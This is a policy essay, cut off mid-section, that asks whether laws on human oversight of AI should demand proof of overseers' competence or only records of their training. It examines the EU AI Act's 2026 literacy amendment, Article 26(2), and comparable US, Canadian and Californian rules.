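# Should Regulators Require Proof That the People Overseeing AI Understand It, or Only Proof That They Were Trained?

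## Duties to train and duties to show competence

Many laws and policies rely on human oversight of AI, in which a person (the overseer) monitors what an AI system produces and can correct, override or stop it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 of these policies from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. All of them need an overseer who can tell when the system is wrong.

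A regulator can try to secure overseers' competence in two ways. A process duty obliges the employer to take and record steps, such as training, regardless of what the overseer learns from them. An outcome duty is met only if the overseer shows the required understanding or performance. Legislators are still moving between the two. In 2026, for example, an amendment changed the EU AI Act's provision on staff "AI literacy" from ensuring it to supporting it.

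A caseworker in a welfare agency, for example, decides applications for housing benefit. Software compares each application with other records and recommends that the agency pay or refuse, and she sees both the recommendation and the file. A process duty would require her employer to put her through a course on the system, perhaps every year, and keep a record for inspectors to see. An outcome duty would require proof that she can do the job. The employer might give her forty old applications, some with wrong recommendations, test whether she spots the wrong ones and accepts the right ones, and show inspectors her results.

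An employer can meet either duty without meeting the other. If a reviewer slept through the course, her employer has met the duty to train but may well fail the duty to show competence. If she missed the course but has handled housing claims for twenty years, and sees at once that the software has confused two tenants with the same surname, her employer has failed the duty to train but may well meet the duty to show competence.

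The outcome duty aims at competence, which is the ability to do the overseeing task, above all to notice when the system is wrong and act on it. Knowing facts about AI is only part of that. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Green divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, the caseworker fails to act because the software raised no alert, for example about a missing payslip. In a commission error, she follows a wrong recommendation even though the file in front of her contradicts it.

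Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias becomes more likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to focus on other things. After a long period without bad consequences, this can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A caseworker could define automation bias correctly in a quiz and still make both kinds of error the same day. Green reads the older experiments as showing that training can reduce the bias but cannot eliminate it.

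### What counts as evidence

A regulator who writes either duty has to choose what to accept from five kinds of evidence, which range roughly from weak to strong.

Attendance is the weakest evidence of competence. An attendance record is easy to produce and hard to dispute, but it shows only that a caseworker was in the room or had the course open in her browser.

A knowledge test shows a little more, namely that she can say what data the software uses and where it tends to fail. But an examiner who asks about confused surnames has already told her what problem to think about, while in her ordinary work no one tells her which file has the problem.

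A simulated task removes that help. She works through applications without knowing which recommendations are wrong. The examiner needs to know both the share of wrong recommendations she caught and the share of right ones she overturned, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. Green cites experiments in which people made both mistakes, relying on inaccurate algorithmic advice and discounting accurate advice. A short test also gives an imprecise score. If the test contains twenty wrong recommendations and she catches sixteen, her score is 80 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. An employer who wanted to tell a good overseer from a mediocre one would need a much longer test, or several.

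Errors the overseer catches on the job are even better evidence, because she catches them under her normal workload and fatigue. But the agency doesn't know how many errors she missed, so it can't tell what share she catches unless someone decides a sample of cases a second time or plants known errors and counts how many she detects. Counting how often she overrides the algorithm doesn't measure this. Some guidance documents in Green's survey treat frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the human adds nothing, but a high override rate can also be a bad sign. Judges in several American jurisdictions regularly departed from risk scores to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release.

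The last measure is harm avoided, which here means fewer wrongful refusals. Avoiding harm is the law's purpose, and there is no better evidence about the policy, but it is poor evidence about one caseworker. The number of wrongful refusals also depends on the software, the applicants and the appeals office, and the figures omit tenants who never appeal.

Any of the last four can pass for an "outcome". A quiz score is an outcome of the course, an overseer's catch rate is an outcome of her skill and working conditions, and a fall in wrongful refusals is an outcome of the whole system. A legislature that votes to require outcomes rather than process may therefore end up requiring only a quiz with ten multiple-choice questions.

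### Where the two duties fall among types of regulation

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they intervene: planning, acting, or producing outputs, some of which matter to the public, like pollution or safe food. Technology-based regulation targets the acting stage and prescribes the equipment or steps a firm must use. Performance-based regulation targets the output stage and sets a required result, but leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation targets the planning stage and requires firms to analyse their own risks and plan for them, without fixing the method or the result.

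They start by assuming that firms usually know better than the government how to reach a public goal, but have too little reason to spend money on it or to share what they know. Which type of rule makes best use of that knowledge depends on how much it costs the government to measure outputs accurately, and on how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied, or technology changing |
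|---|---|---|
| **Outputs cheap to measure** | Performance-based or technology-based | Performance-based |
| **Outputs costly to measure** | Technology-based | Management-based |

Management-based regulation has its place in this table largely because the other types don't fit there. Coglianese and Lazer present the scheme as general considerations that apply other things being equal, and they note that regulators often combine the types. They also warn that firms may treat planning as a paper exercise, and that regulators must often make firms both write a plan and carry it out.

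A training duty can apply at either of two stages. A law that fixes the course (six hours, set topics, every two years) prescribes a step, which is technology-based regulation. A law that tells the agency to work out what its own overseers need and to plan for it is management-based regulation, and Coglianese and Lazer list employee training policies among the usual contents of such plans. The regulator does not look at an output in either case.

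A competence test is harder to classify. To the training manager it looks performance-based, because it fixes the result and leaves the method open. The agency can use lectures or apprenticeships, or hire people who already know the work. To the tenant, the caseworker's competence is a means to a correct decision, which also depends on accurate software and enough time.

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 study of high-hazard industries, separates rules about means from rules about ends, and "micro" rules, aimed at one contributor to a problem, from "macro" rules, aimed at the problem itself. A hazard-awareness training programme for workers is a means. A general duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards is a macro-end. A micro-end falls between the two, and one of the chapter's examples is a demonstrated capability to evacuate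 a building within a set time. A competence test for overseers resembles the evacuation requirement because it calls for proof, before any harm occurs, of a capability that should prevent it. The chapter also describes a mixed form, in which a firm must use protective equipment (means) that has passed a fire test (ends). A law under which only certified caseworkers may confirm a refusal would have the same form, with a person in place of the equipment.

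On Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, a competence test can also serve as performance-based regulation of safety only if its scores correlate well with safety. They let the regulator measure a proxy instead of the output when the two are well correlated, and even let it project outputs from inputs. For example, a regulator can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into a process, without a detector. Chemistry guarantees that relation, but someone would have to measure how a caseworker's score on forty test files relates to the number of tenants her office wrongly refuses in a year, for that software and that kind of claim. A training duty is harder to justify this way because it needs the same link and also one between the course and competence.

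The two conditions apply to overseers as well as to firms. A regulator can build one bank of test files and spread the cost when hundreds of offices use the same software to apply the same benefit rules. For a tool that a single company has built for its own use, the bank would cost nearly as much and serve only a handful of people. A uniform course has a similar problem, since what a caseworker needs to know about her system would be of little use to a radiologist.

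### The case for regulating AI through management duties

Coglianese has since applied the scheme to AI, arguing with Crum in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that the technology belongs in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. AI's uses range from cancer screening to film recommendations, its models differ in architecture and training data, and firms keep changing them after release. A regulator therefore cannot prescribe one design for all AI, and it usually cannot specify the results either. In an earlier essay in The Regulatory Review, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese observed that voluntary performance guidelines tend to call for algorithms that are "fair", "safe" or "explainable", and that nobody has turned such words into something an inspector could measure.

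The remaining option is to make each firm manage its own risks. Under Coglianese and Crum's proposal, a firm would document what its system is for, identify how it could fail and whom it could hurt, adopt procedures to guard against those failures, and keep monitoring. Regulators or outside auditors would inspect both the paperwork and the practice. Staff training would "almost certainly" be part of any such plan. Coglianese and Crum compare it to the training pilots receive when cockpit technology changes. Pilots also have to pass tests, so the comparison supports testing as well as training, though they don't take it that far.

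The title of Coglianese and Crum's paper compares their approach to a leash, which, unlike a guardrail, protects passers-by only while someone holds it. They say plainly that the approach depends on continuous human vigilance, which is a large assumption. In one of their own examples, a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018 detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but the software could not identify her. The human in the driver's seat, whose task was to take over when the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone.

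Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. That would have helped with the software but not with the driver's inattention. An ordinary competence test probably would not have helped with her inattention either, since she presumably knew how to brake. A regulator can learn whether drivers pay attention only from evidence gathered on the job. So the case counts against relying on a management plan alone or on a one-off examination.

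They do accept performance tests for some AI tools. Where a tool performs a narrow, well-defined task, or forms part of a larger system, a regulator can reasonably expect it to pass a test, as an AI-assisted braking system should pass the standard test for brakes. General-purpose models are much harder to test because their uses are so varied. This concession is about tools, but the reasoning also applies to the people who oversee them. If a task is narrow enough for the tool to have right answers, the overseer can be tested against those answers too. The overseer may be testable even when the tool is built on a general-purpose model. If the caseworker's agency used such a model, her own task would still be narrow, because she would only be deciding whether a claimant qualifies under the housing rules.

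Firms under management duties can also slip into practices that, in Coglianese and Crum's words, "go through the motions". In an earlier essay, Coglianese raises the possibility that impact assessments and audits become rote paperwork even in firms that took them seriously at first. This can easily happen with training, since an agency can show the same slides to a full room every year.

Tests of competence can also mislead. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) recounts how Volkswagen's diesel cars met the emissions standard on paper while emitting up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed from the legal limits. American regulators had a similar problem with truck engines in the 1990s. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes a milder version as "teaching to the test", where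 a firm satisfies the letter of a standard at the expense of its purpose. An agency that knows the forty test files can train its staff on those files. Even without cheating, a caseworker who knows she is being tested will probably read more carefully than she does on a busy day. Fresh cases and unannounced checks reduce both problems but cost more. Despite such failures, Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, advises comparing each alternative as it would actually be enforced, rather than concluding that regulators should give up performance rules. Training duties can fairly be judged the same way.

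### What an overseer needs besides competence

A perfectly competent caseworker can still be useless as a safeguard. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective at reducing risk:

- causal power, meaning that she can really change what happens;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what her intervention would lead to;
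- self-control, which covers being able to keep her attention on the task and to carry out what she decides;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they treat it as something that helps a person meet the conditions. They doubt that anyone could be effective without it, but it is not sufficient on its own.

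The overseer in the welfare office also needs time, information and authority. If she has ninety seconds for each file, she cannot look for the missing payslip, even if she knows she should. If the screen shows her the recommendation without the records behind it, she has nothing to check it against. If her manager reinstates the software's decision whenever she changes it, her override button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. They also suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand because she expects trouble explaining herself. Some agencies require such written justifications, and Green lists them among the measures that researchers should evaluate.

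Authority and understanding may also affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The result is only suggestive because it concerns feelings, not measured skill, but it gives a reason to doubt that an employer can train understanding into people whose decisions do not count. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs and similarly recommends giving overseers autonomy and a task stimulating enough to hold their attention.

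Green is more pessimistic. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight suggest three components: the overseer has the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. Green argues that each is either unlikely to improve decisions or extremely hard to achieve. Officials who already have the authority to override an algorithm often use it badly, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues read a similar literature as mixed and cite cases in which operators did catch a system's errors, including one from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that Green also acknowledges. They disagree partly about the burden of proof, since Green would presume that oversight fails until an agency shows otherwise.

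Green argues that oversight policies shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the front-line staff who operate it. A competence certificate could make that worse. After a wrongful refusal, the agency could point out that the caseworker had passed her test and not mention that she had only ninety seconds for the case.

Green would instead require the agency to justify the tool before adopting it. The agency would run experiments, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will do the work. It would go ahead only if the results suggest that people can perform the oversight and that decisions improve. The public or an elected body would have to approve, and monitoring would continue after adoption. This is also an outcome duty, but it applies to the whole arrangement rather than to one employee. If caseworkers in such a trial caught too few errors, the agency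 could retrain them, give them more time per file, repair the software or abandon it. A duty to test the caseworker alone gives the agency a reason to consider only retraining.

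## The EU AI Act: from ensuring AI literacy to supporting it

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two duties about what people who work with AI should understand. Article 4 concerns the "AI literacy" of almost everyone who operates an AI system at work, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. It binds providers (organisations that develop AI systems or put them on the market) and deployers (organisations that use them). Article 26(2) binds only deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit, and requires the people who oversee those systems to be competent. In July 2026 the EU weakened Article 4 and postponed Article 26(2) by a year or more.

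### The wording of Article 4

Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, added the literacy duty while negotiating the Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had not proposed the duty and so had not assessed its cost, according to a Commission staff working document that the Council later circulated. The duty took effect on 2 February 2025. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) quotes the original wording, which required providers and deployers to "take measures to ensure", "to their best extent", that their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy.

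This wording mixed an outcome with a process, since a "sufficient level" describes what staff know, while "take measures" and "to their best extent" describe effort. A firm whose staff fell short therefore had a defence if it had done all it could. That defence was demanding, because a firm that had done only a little could not claim to have done its best.

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to remove the duty from firms. The Commission and the member states would only have encouraged providers and deployers to give their staff a sufficient level of literacy. A compromise text that the Council's presidency circulated in February 2026 kept this approach and left other duties on training and competence intact. Estonia objected in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), arguing that governments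 should help firms meet the obligation instead of taking it over. Parliament also wanted firms to keep a duty. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for amendments that included a requirement for firms to take steps to help improve staff literacy.

The final text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is much closer to Parliament's position than to the Commission's.

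| Version | Who must act | What they must do | Level of literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as adopted, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure literacy, "to their best extent" | "Sufficient" |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage firms to provide literacy | "Sufficient", but binding on no firm |
| Council presidency text, February 2026 | Commission and member states | Encourage firms, drawing on EU competence frameworks | "Sufficient", but binding on no firm |
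| Parliament's position, 2026 | Firms | Take steps to help improve literacy | None stated |
| In force since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to "support the development" of literacy | None guaranteed for any individual |

The new Article 4 covers the same people as the old one. Firms must still take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. But the new text drops the phrases "to their best extent" and "sufficient level", and adds that firms need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

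Suppose an inspector quizzes the staff of an office and finds that they do not know their chatbot can invent facts. Under the old wording of Article 4, this would have been evidence of a breach, and the employer would have had to show that it had done its best. Under the new wording, one employee's ignorance is no longer evidence of a breach. If the whole office failed, the inspector could still argue that the employer had ignored what its staff knew when it chose how to support their AI literacy, but she would be challenging that choice rather than the result. Article 4 now imposes only a light duty to follow a process, which an emailed leaflet might satisfy.

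Two additions may make the duty more specific. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member state representatives, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

The old wording applied for almost eighteen months. National authorities were due to begin enforcing it on 2 August 2026, but the amendment took effect six days earlier, so they never had to decide what "sufficient" meant.

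### The reasons for the change

EU laws open with numbered recitals that explain their purpose. In recital 8 of Regulation 2026/1744, the legislators give three reasons for softening Article 4. The first is that stakeholders' experience shows a strict duty does not suit every kind of provider and deployer. The second is that data indicate the duty creates an extra burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises". The third is that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires.

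In the working document, Commission staff found average training costs hard to estimate, so they assumed that Article 4 cost each company up to €1,000 a year beyond the training it would have provided anyway. They multiplied this by the estimated 222,750 EU companies that have ten or more employees and use AI, which gave a saving of up to €222.75 million a year. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, gives the Commission's estimate for all its changes to the AI Act as up to €429.5 million, so the literacy change accounted for more than half.

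The only survey behind the €1,000 estimate asked signatories of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for organisations preparing for the Act, what they expected to pay. About 36 per cent said up to €10,000 a year, and about 8 per cent said more than €100,000. The published percentages exactly match 36 answers (13 out of 36 is 36.11 per cent), so the sample was probably tiny. Nearly half of the companies surveyed were large, and the staff reasoned that a training duty costs larger companies more, so they set their average far lower.

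That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the claim that the burden falls "particularly" on small firms. A small firm may well pay more relative to its turnover, or lose more of its only manager's time, but the staff did not calculate either. They also left out companies with fewer than ten employees, which make up 94 per cent of the EU's small and medium-sized enterprises. For the smallest company they counted, €1,000 comes to €100 per employee.

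The estimate was also based on the Commission's plan to remove the duty altogether. The legislators kept a duty, so the actual saving should be smaller. The estimate covers only costs and leaves out the benefit of any mistakes that better-informed staff might catch. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* similarly criticises the projected savings of the wider package as an "overly simplistic, one-sided calculation".

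The complaint that a strict duty does not suit everyone is only slightly stronger. In its proposal, the Commission called Article 4 a "one-size-fits-all solution", although the 2024 wording already required firms to adapt their measures to their staff and systems. The legislators dropped that phrase from recital 8 and objected to "stringent obligations" instead. According to Niestadt, small and medium-sized enterprises that answered the Commission's call for evidence asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

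The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a set of answers to member states from January, gives a better argument for the change. The Commission said the duty was "vaguely formulated", yet authorities could enforce it with fines. An employer could not know in advance whether a two-hour course was enough. The Commission considered making Article 4 more detailed, but thought this would be hard because suitable measures vary so much with an organisation's size, sector and systems. It also considered keeping the duty without penalties, but thought this would probably undermine the duty's purpose. The legislators have reduced the uncertainty by requiring less, but have not made it any clearer what staff should know.

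Many companies train their staff in AI literacy voluntarily, and the Commission's staff relied on this when they counted only the extra cost of a legal duty. Both the cost and the benefit of the duty therefore come mostly from companies that would not otherwise train their staff. The European Data Protection Board, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the consumer organisation BEUC all opposed weakening the duty. So did the Standing Committee of European Doctors, which wanted to keep the requirement for a "sufficient level" of literacy. Telecoms companies supported the change.

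### What the Commission accepts as compliance

The European Commission explains Article 4 in *AI Literacy*, a page of questions and answers. It wrote the page for the article's old wording and updated it on 27 July 2026, the day the amendment took effect. The answers it gave in 2025 were already undemanding, and an employer is unlikely to need stronger evidence now that the article requires less.

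Under those answers, an employer needs no certificate and does not have to measure what its employees know, though it can keep an internal record of training or other guidance. At a minimum, the employer had to give its staff a general understanding of AI, consider whether it was a provider or a deployer and what risks its systems posed, and base its measures on that analysis. Asking staff to read the instructions would often not be enough. A company whose employees used ChatGPT to write advertisements had to tell them about specific risks such as hallucination, when a model states false things as fact. The Commission also collects examples of literacy programmes, but an employer that copies one is not presumed to have complied.

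A welfare agency could meet Article 4 with attendance records, which are the weakest evidence of competence. When member states asked in January how to measure AI literacy, the European Commission offered no method. It replied that general requirements are hard to set because literacy serves different purposes and covers many forms of competence, and it suggested continuing with voluntary guidance.

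National market surveillance authorities handle enforcement and can impose penalties under national law. Penalties must be proportionate, and the Commission considers them more likely where there is proof that an incident resulted from a lack of training. The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so they would have to sue under national rules. Regulation 2026/1744 gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of some systems built on general-purpose models, where the same corporate group develops both the system and the model. Most other deployers, including welfare agencies, remain under national supervision.

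### The stricter duty for high-risk systems

Software that recommends whether to pay or refuse housing benefit would normally count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act divides responsibility for oversight of such systems between the provider and the deployer.

Article 14 applies to the provider. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

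- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene or stop the system.

The word "enable" means that a provider can comply by building clear screens and honestly describing where the software fails, even if the caseworker never reads the description.

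Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. While the EU was debating Article 4, the Commission pointed to this provision as a safeguard that would remain, and the legislators did not change its wording.

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. Under recital 40 of Regulation 2026/1744, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. The legislators attributed the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 is therefore the only duty in the AI Act about the caseworker's understanding.

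Some systems will be exempt for longer. Recital 39 allows further units of the same type and model to enter service without additional obligations if the provider lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the relevant date and the design stays unchanged. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but none for systems in private use. A bank could therefore use an old credit-scoring tool for years without having to meet the competence duty.

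### Is Article 26(2) an outcome duty?

As worded, Article 26(2) of the AI Act mostly requires that overseers be competent, not just trained. The deployer must choose someone who has the necessary competence, and the Act does not excuse a deployer for having tried. If an agency sends a caseworker on an excellent course and she learns nothing, the agency breaches Article 26(2) by putting her in charge of its AI software.

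Yet the article lists training as a separate requirement from competence. The experienced caseworker who missed the course might therefore meet the competence requirement but fail the training requirement, unless her experience counts as training. Authority and support are conditions of the job and don't show what she knows. Requiring them partly answers the objection that a competent overseer is useless without time or power.

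The article requires the caseworker to be competent but doesn't require anyone to check that she is. It mandates no test, pass mark or record of results, and "necessary" is no more precise than "sufficient" was. The Commission's best argument for softening Article 4, that a vague duty should not carry fines, therefore applies to Article 26(2) as well. The stakes are higher here, because a company that breaches its duties as a deployer of a high-risk system faces fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies.

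To verify compliance, a national authority could start with documents. Course records would show training, and internal rules on who may overrule the software would show authority, at least on paper. To assess competence, it would need to examine the work itself. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep system logs under their control for at least six months. An inspector could draw 200 logged applications, have experienced officials decide them again without seeing the software's recommendation, and check how many of the software's mistakes the caseworker had corrected.

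Measuring how many of the software's mistakes people catch would work better for an office than for one person. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, 200 files contain about ten mistakes. A caseworker who caught five of them would have a measured catch rate of 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 19 to 81 per cent. Pooling the results of thirty caseworkers would give a reasonably precise rate for the office, but 6,000 files would have to be decided a second time. Few inspectors will have the staff for that, so most will probably ask for the training file instead.

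What authorities accept as proof of competence will depend heavily on guidance. In November 2025 the European Commission said it was still preparing guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and separate guidelines on the requirements for the systems themselves. It had already said that the latter would touch on literacy in connection with human oversight. Technical standards may help less, since they deal mainly with how a provider builds and documents a system. Denmark asked for the relevant guidance at least six months before the rules apply, and the small-business association SMEunited wanted no high-risk rules to apply until standards and guidance were available. If the Commission tells authorities to accept a course record as proof of competence, Article 26(2) will become a process duty in practice.

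### Interface's three tiers

In August 2026 the European think tank Interface proposed a way to decide who needs training and who needs a test. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) sorts people by how much they use AI and how serious the consequences are, regardless of job title or seniority.

The lowest tier covers everyone who works for the organisation, including contractors. They should know what AI is, which systems the organisation uses and what generally goes wrong, and a record of awareness training is enough evidence. The middle tier covers people whose jobs require them to use AI. They should also know how their own systems fail and how to check the output, and the employer should keep training records with a written explanation of how the training fits the risks. Only the top tier, for people who operate or oversee high-risk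 systems, calls for a documented assessment of competence. The assessment covers recognising malfunctions, detecting bias and knowing when to intervene, and the employer should review it at least once a year and whenever the system changes.

This division fits the amended Act well. Article 4 now requires only supportive measures, and records can prove that an organisation took them. They cannot prove the competence that Article 26(2) requires. Interface's web edition of the brief (2026), which takes account of the July amendment, similarly distinguishes completion records, which show that a measure took place, from assessments, which could show whether understanding improved.

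Velasco and her co-authors also found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, corporate or public, does what Article 4 called for before the amendment. They suggest three explanations. Companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, whereas the law is concerned with how systems fail and cause harm. Nobody accredits the courses, so sellers have a strong incentive to offer something that looks compliant without checking whether anyone learns from it. And there is no suitable test of AI literacy. A 2024 review by Lintner found that the validated tests were made for students and the general public, that researchers had checked few beyond basic validity, and that nobody had tested any across cultures.

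The lack of evidence weakens the case for treating attendance as a stand-in for understanding, though it doesn't show that the courses fail, and trials of specific kinds of AI training are a separate matter. It is also why Velasco and colleagues warn in the brief that a certificate awarded now would lend "the look of rigour to untested courses". They want governments to commission a validated measure first.

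There is some tension between this warning and the top tier. If nobody can yet measure AI literacy properly, it is not obvious what an employer should put in a documented competence assessment, and the brief neither describes a test nor sets a pass mark. An employer could fill in a form once a year and call it an assessment. The problem is smaller than it looks, though, because the top tier does not need a general test of AI literacy. A welfare agency can test its caseworkers on old applications with known errors and use the results to decide whom to assign to its own software. The results would not show whether the same people could oversee a credit-scoring model, so they would be a poor qualification for other jobs.

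### The small-business objection

Small firms have reason to worry about any duty that needs a specialist to interpret it. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, complains that there are about a thousand pages of material, more than a small organisation can study systematically, "let alone implement". It welcomed the plan to replace the blanket literacy duty. ACT (2026), an industry association, argues that practical training resources and clear guidance can work better than "ill-defined legal duties", particularly for firms without compliance teams. But ACT adds that EU programmes should complement, not replace, each organisation's own responsibility to understand its technology.

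The objection is convincing against a competence test for every employee who uses a chatbot. It is weaker against Interface's proposal, under which a bakery that drafts its advertisements with AI would need only a record of some basic training.

The hard case is a small firm with a high-risk system. A recruitment agency with twelve employees that screens applicants with AI must comply with Article 26(2) just as a large bank must, because a wrongful rejection harms an applicant as much from either one. Yet the agency might have only one overseer, and it would need about as long as the bank to collect forty old applications with known errors. If the supplier updated the software every few months, Interface's rule would require the agency to repeat the assessment each time.

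Clearer guidance would help such a firm, but the firm would still have to pay for the test. The supplier is better placed to do so, because it knows where its software fails and may sell it to hundreds of agencies. It could prepare one set of test applications for all of them and revise the set with every update. The Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to offer deployers training where appropriate, as part of managing the systems' risks. The Commission could recommend in its guidelines that providers also supply test cases.

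## AI rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom

The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have counterparts to the EU AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers, and like the Act, they set no pass mark. A US memorandum and a Canadian directive tell government departments how to prepare their staff to work with AI. In California and the UK, competence can determine whether certain data protection rules apply. Those rules cover decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement, so an organisation can avoid them if a competent person takes part in the decision.

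### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for the US federal government, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It puts extra duties on agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must treat software for deciding access to public housing or federal benefits as high-impact unless they explain in writing why it is not. An agency could argue, for instance, that its caseworkers rely mainly on their own reading of the file, but pointing out that a human oversees the decision is not enough.

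Agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI", so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it, and the agency decides how often to repeat it.

The word "assessment" makes this more than a duty to train. The heading, "Human Training and Assessment", also includes it, which suggests that agencies must assess the operators and not just the software. But Vought gives no further detail, so an agency could choose anything from a short quiz to a simulated task, with any pass mark or none.

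Each agency had until 3 April 2026 to document that it had put this and the other minimum practices in place, and must be ready to report to OMB. If a benefits office replaces its fraud-detection software but keeps giving staff the course on the old product, it fails its duty because the training is no longer specific to the system. It must then stop using the new software until it complies. This is a severe penalty on paper, because the agency loses the tool it bought to save work.

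However, the agency itself judges whether it complies, unless OMB asks. Its chief AI officer can also waive the requirement after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Small pilot projects are exempt if the officer certifies them. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a tenant whose claim the agency refused could not rely on it in court to challenge the caseworker's training.

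Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and, every two years until 2036, a plan for complying with the memorandum. The first plans were due at the end of September 2025. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish how their operators performed in any assessment.

### Canadian federal departments

Canada's rule specifies training more precisely but requires less proof of competence. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by adding a reviewer.

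In its 2023 version, the directive makes a senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for "adequate employee training" in the system's design, function and implementation. The training should enable staff to "review, explain and oversee its operations". That aim comes close to competence, but an appendix sets out what departments must actually do, according to the impact of the decision:

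- Level I, little or no impact: no training requirement.
- Level II, moderate impact that people can probably reverse: documentation on how the system works.
- Level III, high impact that can be difficult to reverse: the same documentation, and staff must complete training courses.
- Level IV, very high and often irreversible impact: documentation, recurring courses and "a means to verify that training has been completed".

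Even at level IV, the department has to verify only that staff finished the course. The duty is about process at every level, and it is weakest at levels III and IV, where the directive depends most on people because a human must make the final decision.

Departments work out the level themselves using a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and must publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tells them to be ready to supply documentary evidence on request and to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On a question about risk, that could lower the level, and a department that knows little about its software might then need to train its staff less.

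A department using a level III system would typically break the rule by letting new caseworkers start before they had taken the course. An inspector could detect this in minutes by comparing start dates with course records, and this ease of checking is the rule's main advantage. The consequences are less clear, because the Financial Administration Act lets the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and management, take any measure it considers appropriate against the institution or individuals. Unlike M-25-21, the directive does not automatically require the department to switch the software off.

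The Secretariat has reviewed the directive since, and proposed amendments in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

### California: competence as a condition for an exemption

California's regulations apply to private businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about consumers. The definition, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to decide "without human involvement". A reviewer's work counts as human involvement only if they "know how to interpret and use the technology's output", analyse that output along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

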